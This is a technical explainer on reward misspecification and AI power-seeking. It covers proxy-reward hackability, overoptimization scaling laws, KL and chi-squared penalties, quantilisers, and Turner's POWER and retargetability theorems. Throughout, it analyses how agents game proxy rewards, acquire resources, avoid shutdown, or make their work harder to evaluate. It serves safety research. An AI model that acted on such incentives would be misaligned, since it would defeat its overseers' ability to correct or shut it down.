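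In simulations, agents that used the method entered lava much less often than agents that took the reward literally, even when they saw 50 numerical measurements of each square instead of a label such as "lava". Both did worse when the written reward depended on a program that sorted squares into known terrain types. The program sometimes misclassified lava as the target, which misled the literal agents. The method had a different difficulty, because it had to use a weighted sum of the original measurements to account for behaviour planned from the program's terrain types.

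The method is attractive because it could replace a long list of penalties for gaining power. If the engineers tested the server agent only where it could not obtain more machines, the lack of a penalty for obtaining them would not be evidence of what the company wants. A cautious agent would not buy, rent or borrow more machines.

That depends on what happened in the tests. If the test system offered cheap rentals and the engineers failed to notice, the method would take the missing penalty as a sign that the company did not mind them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones. A server agent meets something new almost every day, so it would often refuse useful work. The researchers expect that agents will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. This would reduce the number of refusals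 but take up people's time.

The agent can consider only the possible true rewards that its designers have made available to it. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), it needs a prior over these rewards and a feasible way to update that prior. The original experiments used weighted sums of features as rewards and a simple model of how designers make mistakes. If none of the server agent's features distinguishes a machine that the company controls from one that only the agent controls, no reward it can consider will penalise the difference, so its caution will not extend to that way of gaining power.

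## When maximising a proxy reward lowers the true one

An incomplete reward can still be a good guide if an agent that does better by it also does better by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues formalised this condition. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the functions are *unhackable*, and training that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true one.

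### Cleaning three rooms

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning both other rooms (true value 2). A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. The robot can raise its proxy score only by cleaning more of the two rewarded rooms, and even if it stops cleaning the kitchen to do so, the true value doesn't fall.

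Wrong weights can be harmless too. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for every room. If the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone even though their true value is only 2.5.

All this assumes that the robot follows one of eight fixed plans. The result changes if it can leave things to chance. Here are two policies under the proxy that omits only the kitchen:

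| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Always cleans the attic and nothing else | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by 0.1 but lowers the true reward by almost 1. The proxy is therefore hackable if the robot can randomise, even though it was safe when the robot had only eight plans to choose from.

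### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Two reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises one reward while lowering the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions that are unhackable on a set containing an open set must be equivalent, unless one of them is trivial. Equivalent functions rank all the policies in the set identically, and a trivial function gives them all the same value. A set of policies is open if any small enough change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies whose value is within some small margin of the best. The result therefore still applies if we consider only competent agents.

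The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by the policy's *visit count*, the discounted number of times it takes that action in that state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a geometric picture. At any policy, each reward function has a direction of steepest improvement. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. For example, the robot could raise its chance of cleaning the attic by 0.1 and lower its chance of cleaning the kitchen by 0.2, which would raise the proxy by 0.1 and lower the true reward by 0.1. Such a change is impossible only if the two directions agree at every policy, in which case the functions rank all policies alike.

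Skalse and colleagues also proved that non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist when the set of policies is finite, a theorem that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* restates with a correction. In the corrected version, for any reward function and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on a single line, there is a second reward function that is non-trivial, not equivalent to the first, and unhackable with respect to it. The original omitted the condition about the line, and the theorem fails without it. Along a line, a reward can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant, so two non-trivial rewards must either order the policies identically, which makes them equivalent, or in reverse, which makes them hackable.

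One can find the second function by gradually changing the true reward until two policies are about to swap ranks. At that point they tie, and a proxy that treats them as equal has not reversed any ranking. This method is not much use to a designer who lacks the true reward. It also doesn't cover ordinary training, which adjusts a network's action probabilities continuously.

The impossibility theorem does not quantify the loss, which was a tenth of a point in the last example. The definition of hackability also counts pairs of policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues observe that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, yet the existence of a policy that does so is enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable. They call their definition arguably too strict.

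Measuring the size of a reversal is more informative than only checking whether one exists. For errors in an agent's model of its environment, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a reversal only if both sides of the disagreement exceed some amount ε. The same test works for rewards, where one policy must score more than ε higher than another on the proxy and more than ε lower on the true reward. Under the proxy that omits only the kitchen, no reversal exceeds half a point on both rewards. Under the proxy that rewards only the attic, the limit is one point.

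*Correlated Proxies* uses a definition of reward hacking that is closer to actual harm. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy reward has a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The amount of optimisation also matters under this definition, since a policy may improve on the reference policy's true reward for a long time before falling below it.

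### Sudden and gradual losses

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They mainly tested the effect of enlarging the agents' neural networks. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five the agents' behaviour changed abruptly.

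In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted a short average journey time, but the proxy reward measured average speed. Smaller networks merged the car, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. This raised average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but it also raised average journey time because the stopped car made no progress. Testing only the smaller networks would not have revealed this problem.

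The kind of flaw in the proxy seems to have mattered. The true reward fell in only one of the four cases where the proxy measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and in four of the five where it measured something different or covered only part of the road network. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but they do show that a strong correlation with the true reward is not enough protection, since most of the proxies had one.

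*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a paper from OpenAI, found smoother curves in the same year. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's verdicts. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the best.

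They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score above its starting level follows

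best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The number α sets the early gain and β the later decline. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak comes at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which means taking the answer the proxy scores highest out of about 1,400. Returning to the starting level would take nearly 200 billion answers. Best-of-n is therefore hard to overdo. Reinforcement learning can move much further, since each training step starts from the policy produced by the last.

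Bigger proxy models and more data raised the peak, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. Unlike in the traffic result, a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues' larger networks could carry out a strategy that the smaller ones could not, whereas both language models could already write the answers that the proxy overrated.

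*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same decline in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on data. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the designer has M comparisons and allows a divergence of at most K, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, then

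gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Once K passes roughly ln(pM), further optimisation is pointless without more data, and more data helps slowly. The datasets in the experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M), a 500-fold increase that raises √(ln M) by only 40%. A curve in √(ln M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward, as judged by a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest proxy models, a curve in ln M fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth.

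This theorem explains why the true reward might plateau, but not why it might fall. The proxy in the proof is the average true reward given the data, so an agent that follows it can't expect to do worse than one that chooses blindly. For the true reward to fall, the proxy has to overrate some answers systematically. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reached a similar conclusion from its curves, in which the gold score stopped rising with the proxy. The gold score would have kept rising if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise.

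### Below the best result, or below the starting point

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that the quality of work has several features, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its resources are limited. They also assume that effort on each feature has diminishing returns, and that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a mixture of the evaluation and what its designer really wants. They prove that, under these assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into the features that the evaluation misses, so the true value is below the best possible. It may still be no lower than it would be with no agent.

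The loss from maximising a proxy can be mild, as the server agent example shows. As before, the company has 10 computers and their true value is √a + √b, where *a* is the number the agent uses and *b* the number left to other departments. Suppose the evaluation rewards √a, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the company's interests. It then maximises √a + ½√b, so it takes 8 computers and leaves 2. The true value is 4.24, which is less than the 4.47 the company would get from an equal split but more than the 4.00 it had before the agent started.

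Under Wang and Huang's fifth axiom, each tool adds a feature to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce 55 features and 1,000 tools produce 500,500. A company that could run ten checks per tool would cover every feature with 10 tools, but only 2% of them with 1,000. Wang and Huang conclude that the problem grows without limit as agents gain tools.

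That conclusion is too strong, because Wang and Huang count features without considering how much each one matters. If most interactions between tools hardly matter, a company that checks the important 2% may lose very little. Whether a single overall score can solve the problem depends on whether it responds to every feature that people care about. Wang and Huang argue that no single score can solve it, since one number carries only one dimension of information, but the true reward is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would neglect nothing. They also conjecture that, beyond some level of ability, an agent will put effort into making its work harder to evaluate.

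To separate disappointing results from disastrous ones, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use two different yardsticks. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences, which the paper defines as the one with the shortest description in a programming language. In the building game Minecraft, where a player may have spent months on a city, this could be a random jumble of blocks or an empty world. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

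V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In the paper's small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase scores only slightly below the baseline, and the server agent that leaves other departments two computers does not score below it at all.

An earlier theorem by the same researchers, on how many bits of information a safe reward needs, concerns losses of this serious kind. It assumes that the agent maximises its reward perfectly and that the values of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed. It also assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and that the range of results the agent could bring about is unrelated to how much people value them.

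The assumption about the range of results is doubtful for today's agents. A weak agent can reach only outcomes close to the present state of the world, which people have spent a long time arranging to suit themselves. Marklund and colleagues make the related point that a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would just fall over. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that could rearrange almost anything. The theorem also requires a fixed reward, so it does not apply if people can keep correcting the reward while the agent works. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which contains the theorem, lists such correction as one remedy and limiting the agent's optimisation as another.

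### Staying close to a trusted policy

A common way to limit optimisation is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a policy that people already trust. Developers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence from the original model. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score at any KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

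*Correlated Proxies* argues for a penalty on a different quantity, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, applied to how often the two policies visit each state and take each action. It equals the average squared relative change in these frequencies, weighted by how common they are under the trusted policy. Some short algebra shows why it helps. Rescale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy, and let r be the correlation between them. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an uncorrelated error. A change of policy can raise the average error by at most √χ², so

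gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

If a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, and training raises the proxy by 0.9 at a χ² divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If training instead raises the proxy by 1.5 at a divergence of 9, the bound is (1.5 − 1.8)/0.8, which is negative, so the true reward may have fallen. A designer can therefore obtain a guarantee without knowing the true reward exactly, but must know how well the proxy correlates with it. Measuring that correlation requires some way to judge the true reward on a sample of cases.

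The choice of divergence matters most when the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. One answer in a trillion then has an error above 10,000. A new policy could copy the trusted one but give one of these extreme answers one time in 1,000. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least 10 points, while its average true reward would stay the same. The KL divergence between the two policies is only about 0.02, so a KL penalty would barely discourage the change, whereas the χ² divergence is about a million.

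If errors are normally distributed, exploiting rare, extreme ones isn't worthwhile for the policy. An equally rare error would be about 7 standard deviations, and would raise the policy's proxy reward by 0.007. A slight shift towards better-scoring answers in general could raise it by about 0.2 for the same KL divergence, and part of that gain would be in the true reward.

Kwa and colleagues (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty but no more true reward than the original model. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, loosening the penalty increases true reward. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so this failure may be uncommon in current training. It could become more common if developers reward agents with quantities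 such as profit or page views, which often have heavy tails.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantiliser ranks the actions that a trusted policy might take by proxy reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely the trusted policy was to choose them. With q at 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If the company's human operators cause a disaster in one decision in a million, an agent that quantilises their behaviour will cause a disaster in at most one decision in 10,000.

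The bound holds however wrong the proxy is, because a reward's size affects only where an action ranks. In the heavy-tailed example, the probability of the extreme answers could rise from one in a trillion to at most one in ten billion, far below the one in 1,000 that the KL penalty allowed.

The guarantee limits performance. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the top 1% of actions average about 2.7 standard deviations above the trusted policy's mean, and the agent can do better only with a smaller q, which weakens the bound. On long tasks, an agent that quantilises each decision separately can make a harmful sequence of ten decisions up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. The agent can avoid this by quantilising whole plans, but for a month-long plan, the best 1% of the operators' ordinary months may not be much better than an average one.

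The outcome also depends on the trusted policy. Suppose the operators ask the finance department for another machine whenever the queue gets long, in one decision out of 200, and stop when it clears. A purchase request is then an ordinary action with a high proxy reward for the server agent, and a quantiliser with q at 1% could make one in half of its decisions.

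## Why many reward functions favour gaining power

A second machine helps the server agent finish jobs, and it would also help if the company rewarded the agent for training models or analysing sales. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that the same intermediate aims serve many different goals. Turner and colleagues looked for a proof by fixing an environment, varying the reward function, and working out which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They started from a formal measure of power, which they call POWER.

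### Computing POWER

POWER measures how well an agent in a given state could do across many possible goals. To compute it, draw reward functions at random, find the best return available from the state under each one, and take the average. This average needs two corrections. The agent receives the reward of its current state whatever it does next, so Turner and colleagues subtract that reward. The return also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so they rescale it:

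POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V*(s) is the return from s under the best policy for R, and the average is over the reward functions drawn. The result is the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from the next step onwards, with later steps discounted.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After a permanent shutdown, an agent stays in one state with reward r, so its return is r/(1 − γ). To calculate POWER, we subtract r, which leaves γr/(1 − γ), then multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, which leaves r, and take the average, which is 1/2. The POWER of shutdown is above zero because a random reward function is as likely to reward being switched off as anything else.

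Now suppose the agent can move at the next step to any one of n states and stay there. It picks the state with the highest reward, so POWER is the average of the highest of n random numbers. The chance that all n numbers are below x is xⁿ, so the average of the highest is the area under the curve 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is n/(n + 1). One lasting option gives a POWER of 1/2, two give 2/3 and nine give 9/10, while a tenth would add less than 0.01.

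An option adds less to an agent's POWER if the agent can't stay in it. If the agent can only remain where it is or alternate between two states, it can occupy the other state only every second step, so its POWER lies between 7/12 and 2/3, depending on γ.

The definition assumes that the agent finds the best policy. By that standard a person has the power to win the lottery, since some policy has them buying the winning ticket, but nobody would say that they have this power. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that uses the best policy the agent knows. In their example with five possible final states and uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 when the agent knows how to reach three of the states, and to 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five, so learning about the environment is a way of gaining power.

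POWER also depends on which reward functions are averaged. If they all reward only the shutdown state, shutdown has the highest POWER. A critic could therefore object that any ranking of states by POWER reflects an arbitrary choice of reward functions, and the next step in the theory answers that objection.

### Orbits

A reward function over states assigns a value to each state. Its *orbit* is the set of all reward functions that can be made by rearranging those values among the states. With three states and the values 1, 0 and 0, the orbit has three members, one for each state that could receive the 1. If all three values are different, the orbit has six members.

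Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't come back. One door leads to a single lasting state, A. The other leads to a choice between two lasting states, B and C. If a reward function makes A's door strictly better, swapping the values of A and B makes the other door strictly better, because B now has the higher value that A had and A has the lower value that B had. Swapping the values again restores the original reward function, so different reward functions never turn into the same one. Every reward function in the orbit that favours A's door therefore has its own partner in the orbit that favours the other door.

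So in every orbit, the door with more options is at least as good as A's door for at least half of the members. Ties are possible because a reward function that gives every state the same value is the only member of its orbit, and both doors are equally good under it.

Turner and colleagues define "more options" using visit distributions, which record how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. One action offers at least as many options as another if some swap of states turns every visit distribution available after the second action into one available after the first. The argument is then the same as for the doors. It applies to each orbit separately, so it needs no assumption about which reward functions are likely.

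### The 2021 theorems

One group of results holds at every discount factor. If one state's options include a copy of another's, the state with more options has at least as much POWER for at least half of every orbit. Moving towards more options also tends to be optimal under further conditions, mainly that the agent can't reach the same places by another action. But the copy has to match step by step, including how long each journey takes, and Turner and colleagues admit that this is true in few environments.

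The other group covers agents that maximise average reward per step, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such an agent's average reward depends only on the state it finally stays in or the cycle it repeats for ever. If one set of these lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. In particular, they tend not to end up in any single lasting state when others are available.

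The theorem implies that, for most reward functions in each orbit, a robot that can stand still in the middle of a room would not stay on that exact spot for ever, though it may well cross it. Shutdown is different because an agent can't leave it, so policies that end up elsewhere must avoid shutdown altogether.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER would disempower others. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because fewer agents would remain for it to interact with.

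The optimal path may not be the one that gives an agent more POWER. In an example by Turner and colleagues, one path leads to a state from which the agent can still settle in any of three places, and another leads to a state from which it can settle in only two of them. With uniform rewards, the POWER of the first state is 3/4 and that of the second is 2/3. Yet the second path is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because it reaches its two places sooner, and the first path is better only when the third place is the best. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a more general treatment, proves that power cannot rank every set of options an agent might face.

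### Pac-Man and the n-to-1 ratio

The 2021 theorems guarantee their result for only half of each orbit, even if one action leads to a thousand times as many outcomes as another. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthened the guarantee in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They illustrate it with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple.

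Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. There are six possible arrangements:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six arrangements favour survival. Any three different numbers would give the same result, because each outcome has the highest value in a third of the arrangements, and Pac-Man must survive to reach two of the three outcomes.

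The general condition is *n-fold retargetability*. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger. A decision-making rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, whenever it chooses A, there are n ways of reassigning the values that make it choose B, and no two of these reassignments ever produce the same reward function. Each member of the orbit that leads to A then has n counterparts of its own that lead to B. So at least n times as many members lead to B as to A, and the rule is at least as likely to choose B as A for at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit.

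In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, since one can swap death's value with the cherry's or the apple's. This gives a share of 2/3. If survival led to 500 times as many outcomes as death, the ratio would be at least 500 to 1 and the share at least 99.8%. Turner and colleagues conjectured such a ratio in 2021, and Turner and Tadepalli later proved it.

The same argument applies to many agents that do not maximise anything. The table below applies six decision rules to the six arrangements.

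| Rule for choosing an outcome | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Random, with probability rising exponentially with value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Even a rule that picks the worst outcome leads to survival in four arrangements out of six. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side, so an agent can show it without valuing survival or control. Only the last rule lacks this tendency, because changing the values doesn't affect what it does.

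Turner and Tadepalli's result also covers quantilisers, but only those that start from a uniform distribution over outcomes. If a quantiliser starts from the behaviour of trusted people instead, there is still a limit on how much more likely it can make any action, however the designer assigns the values.

### Skill and retargetability

An agent can respond to a reassigned reward only if it can reach the newly valuable outcome. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player must get past traps to leave the first room. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning program, does not learn to leave the room under any reward of the kind they consider, so reassigning the rewards does not change whether it leaves.

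A better program might explore three more rooms and find a sword there, in addition to the key in the first room. Suppose each item is worth a fixed positive number of points. If the program stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values gives the program a reason to leave and fetch the sword. A program that could explore the whole level would respond to still more changes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, since people value a method that can teach many different tasks. If so, present agents may fail to resist shutdown because they can't find a way to, even where their reward function would favour it.

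### Reward functions are not routes

The n-to-1 ratio counts reward functions, and that count can differ widely from the number of ways one agent with one reward function could gain power.

Suppose a single door leads from the server agent's side to 500 different lasting outcomes, and shutdown is the only lasting outcome on the agent's side. The ratio in favour of going through the door is 500 to 1, but there is only one route to block, and a good lock might be enough. Now suppose that 500 doors all lead to the same lasting outcome. For an agent that maximises average reward, there is now one lasting outcome on each side, so the theorem guarantees only that at least half of each orbit favours going through a door. But to penalise every route, a designer would have to list all 500 doors.

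The theory therefore supports the claim that reward functions will often give agents an unintended incentive to gain power. It does not show that a list of penalties must be incomplete, because that depends on how many routes to power the environment contains and how well the designer can foresee them.

### What the count means for a designer

Turner and colleagues say that, under their conditions, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power if one knows nothing else about it. Designers do not choose reward functions from an orbit at random, though, and the researchers add that designers usually try to write a good one. Even so, the researchers write, it "may be hard to specify orbit elements" that give the agent no reason to seek power in harmful ways.

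The word "may" matters because the theorems do not measure difficulty. In the Pac-Man example, a designer who wants Pac-Man to die only has to assign death a reward of 10. For the server agent, it is also easy to write a rule that ranks shutdown above every other lasting outcome, but an agent that maximised it would have no reason to keep the servers running. The hard part is writing a reward that makes the agent useful and also makes it accept a shutdown when the staff order one. Counting orbit members cannot show how hard that is, since a skilled designer might find one of the few suitable members every time.

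Adding a penalty to a reward function changes its values and so moves it to a different orbit, but the theorems cover that orbit too. No choice of values would make most assignments of them to states favour the smaller set of options. The designer therefore has to assign the values correctly, which in a realistic environment means deciding which values to give to an enormous number of states.

Turner has compared the situation to having good reason to believe that typing random strings usually makes a computer explode. People don't type at random, but anyone who believed this would want to know what causes the explosions before typing a thesis. This is a sensible case for caution but much weaker than a forecast, because the comparison doesn't show how often designers' actual mistakes resemble a random reassignment of values.

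Later work has sometimes described the results more strongly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the two theorems alongside Krakovna and Kramar's extension to learned goals, and concludes that power-seeking is "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are currently possible. The two theorems prove only that a majority of each orbit favours more options in environments with the right structure. Neither can establish what a particular agent will do, and Turner later came to doubt that trained agents treat reward as their goal.

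### Environments without the right structure

The sharpest technical dispute was about which environments the 2021 theorems cover. In a long online exchange with Turner, one critic objected that the paper gave no simple description of these environments and no reason to think that they matter. The critic gave an example with five states in a row, the last of which represents shutdown. In each state, the agent can stay forever or move on to the next, but it can never go back.

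The figures below assume uniform rewards and an agent that cares almost equally about all future steps.

| State | POWER | Reward functions that favour moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 1/2 | None, as the agent can't move |

Every move gives up an option and lowers the agent's POWER. Yet in the first three states most reward functions favour moving on, because the best state probably lies further along the street. So the claim that most reward functions favour the action that keeps the most options open is false in this environment.

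Turner replied that the example fitted the theory, which also concerns where agents end up. Shutdown is the best of the five states for only one reward function in five, so four-fifths of optimal policies stop before reaching it. The theorem about final outcomes holds in the one-way street, but the slogan that optimal policies tend to seek power at each step does not.

Turner agreed that the paper needed a clearer statement of its conditions and supplied one. For an agent that maximises average reward, two actions must lead to separate sets of lasting outcomes, and one set must contain a copy of the other. The street fails this test because an agent that stays in the first state for now can still reach everything it could reach by moving on. Shutdown meets it more easily because a shut-down agent can do nothing that a running agent does.

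Cycles cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent in a hall can visit a study and return, or go through a one-way door to a kitchen and from there to a cellar. It can stay in any of the four rooms. Visiting the study keeps every room within reach, while entering the kitchen closes off the hall and the study. But the kitchen or the cellar is the best room for half of all reward functions, and the study is best for a quarter. An agent that prefers the kitchen or the cellar would waste time by visiting the study first. A commenter used an example with this structure to show that a popular summary of the theorems was false, because it omitted the requirement that the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment. The theorem itself excluded the case.

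Chance events can break the symmetry altogether. The same critic imagined a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random and the final screen records its position. If Pac-Man dies at once, the final screen is certain. If he survives, he can't guarantee any particular final screen, only a spread of probabilities over many. Swapping states can't turn a guaranteed outcome into an uncertain one, so the larger set of options he has by surviving contains no exact copy of the smaller set he has by dying. Turner and colleagues had named irregular randomness as a limit on their results and hoped that later work would handle sets that are "almost similar".

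If an environment fails one of the theorems' conditions, the tendency to seek power is no longer guaranteed, but it may still be present. For example, a condition can fail when a random ghost is added to Pac-Man, yet the ghost hardly makes death more attractive. Turner argued that most environments researchers think about have roughly the right structure, and that the theorems had proved useful in practice for reasoning about new ones. This is plausible for shutdown, but it is a judgement about examples, and the theorems cannot establish how common such environments are.

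### A vase in the way

Turner and the critic also disagreed about a robot in a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues had suggested that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because a robot that leaves it intact can still break it later and so keeps every option it would have with a broken vase. The critic replied that swapping the values of intact and broken in every state turns any reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, so neither kind can be in the majority.

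Turner then distinguished breaking the vase now from breaking it eventually. The critic's swap does show that agents need not generally tend to preserve the vase for good. An agent that will eventually want it broken can still have a reason to wait, such as a task that requires an intact vase. But if breaking the vase now is the quickest way to the best state, waiting has no advantage. The critic was not persuaded even about immediate breakage, and the two did not settle the matter. For a designer, this means that an agent keeping its options open for a while does little to protect anything the reward function leaves out.

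### What the reward can depend on

How many reward functions favour gaining power depends on what they assign values to. Turner and Tadepalli give an example from the start of Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has five possible moves. Suppose the agent dies unless its first move is down. If the reward depends only on the first move, at least four times as many reassignments of the values favour one of the other moves as favour down, so the agent usually dies. If the reward depends on what the agent reaches later, most reward functions favour moving down and staying alive.

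In the extreme case, a reward can depend on the agent's complete history of actions. A dead player can still press buttons, although the presses have no effect, so there are as many possible sequences of presses after death as after survival. Turner accepts that the tendency to survive then disappears. The critic pointed out that a designer could get the same result by including a log of past actions in the state. Turner agreed that POWER would then be the same everywhere if rewards were random and independent across states, but saw no problem, because the description of states and actions determines which goals one can express. Thorstad makes the related objection that if the model replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, the count favours going there.

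In practice, designers write rewards that depend on a few features, such as the number of jobs finished, rather than giving each of a trillion states its own value. Many members of an orbit are therefore reward functions that nobody could write down. Turner later worked out some cases where only the weights of the features vary. In one, going left leads to a triangle and going right to a circle or a star. If the reward depends only on the shape, at least two-thirds of the ways of assigning the weights favour going right, which is more than the theorem guaranteed when each state had its own value.

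With other features, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates. The agent can end up at (−1, −1) on the left or, via (1, 0), at (1, 1) on the right. With weights of −1 and −2, the left is worth 3 points and the right −3. Swapping the weights gives the same values, so the whole orbit favours going left. Similarly, Turner expects an agent in a strategy game to gather resources if at least one of them has a positive weight, but to throw them away if every weight is negative. The server agent has a positive weight on finished jobs, and more machines help it finish them, so this limitation does little to reassure its designer.

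### Partial observability

The 2021 theorems assume a finite environment and an agent that sees the environment's complete state and follows an optimal policy. Real agents rarely meet the last two conditions. The server agent, for example, may not know whether another department needs a machine or whether the staff are discussing a shutdown.

Turner and Tadepalli removed some of these assumptions. Their main theorem applies to any retargetable decision rule, and the environment does not have to be finite. In their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, rewards depend on what the agent observes on the screen instead of on the game's full state. But they say they do not see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. Applying the result to a real training process would also require showing that the process is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli argue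 only informally that training processes are more likely to be retargetable as methods improve.

### Do simple reward functions avoid the problem?

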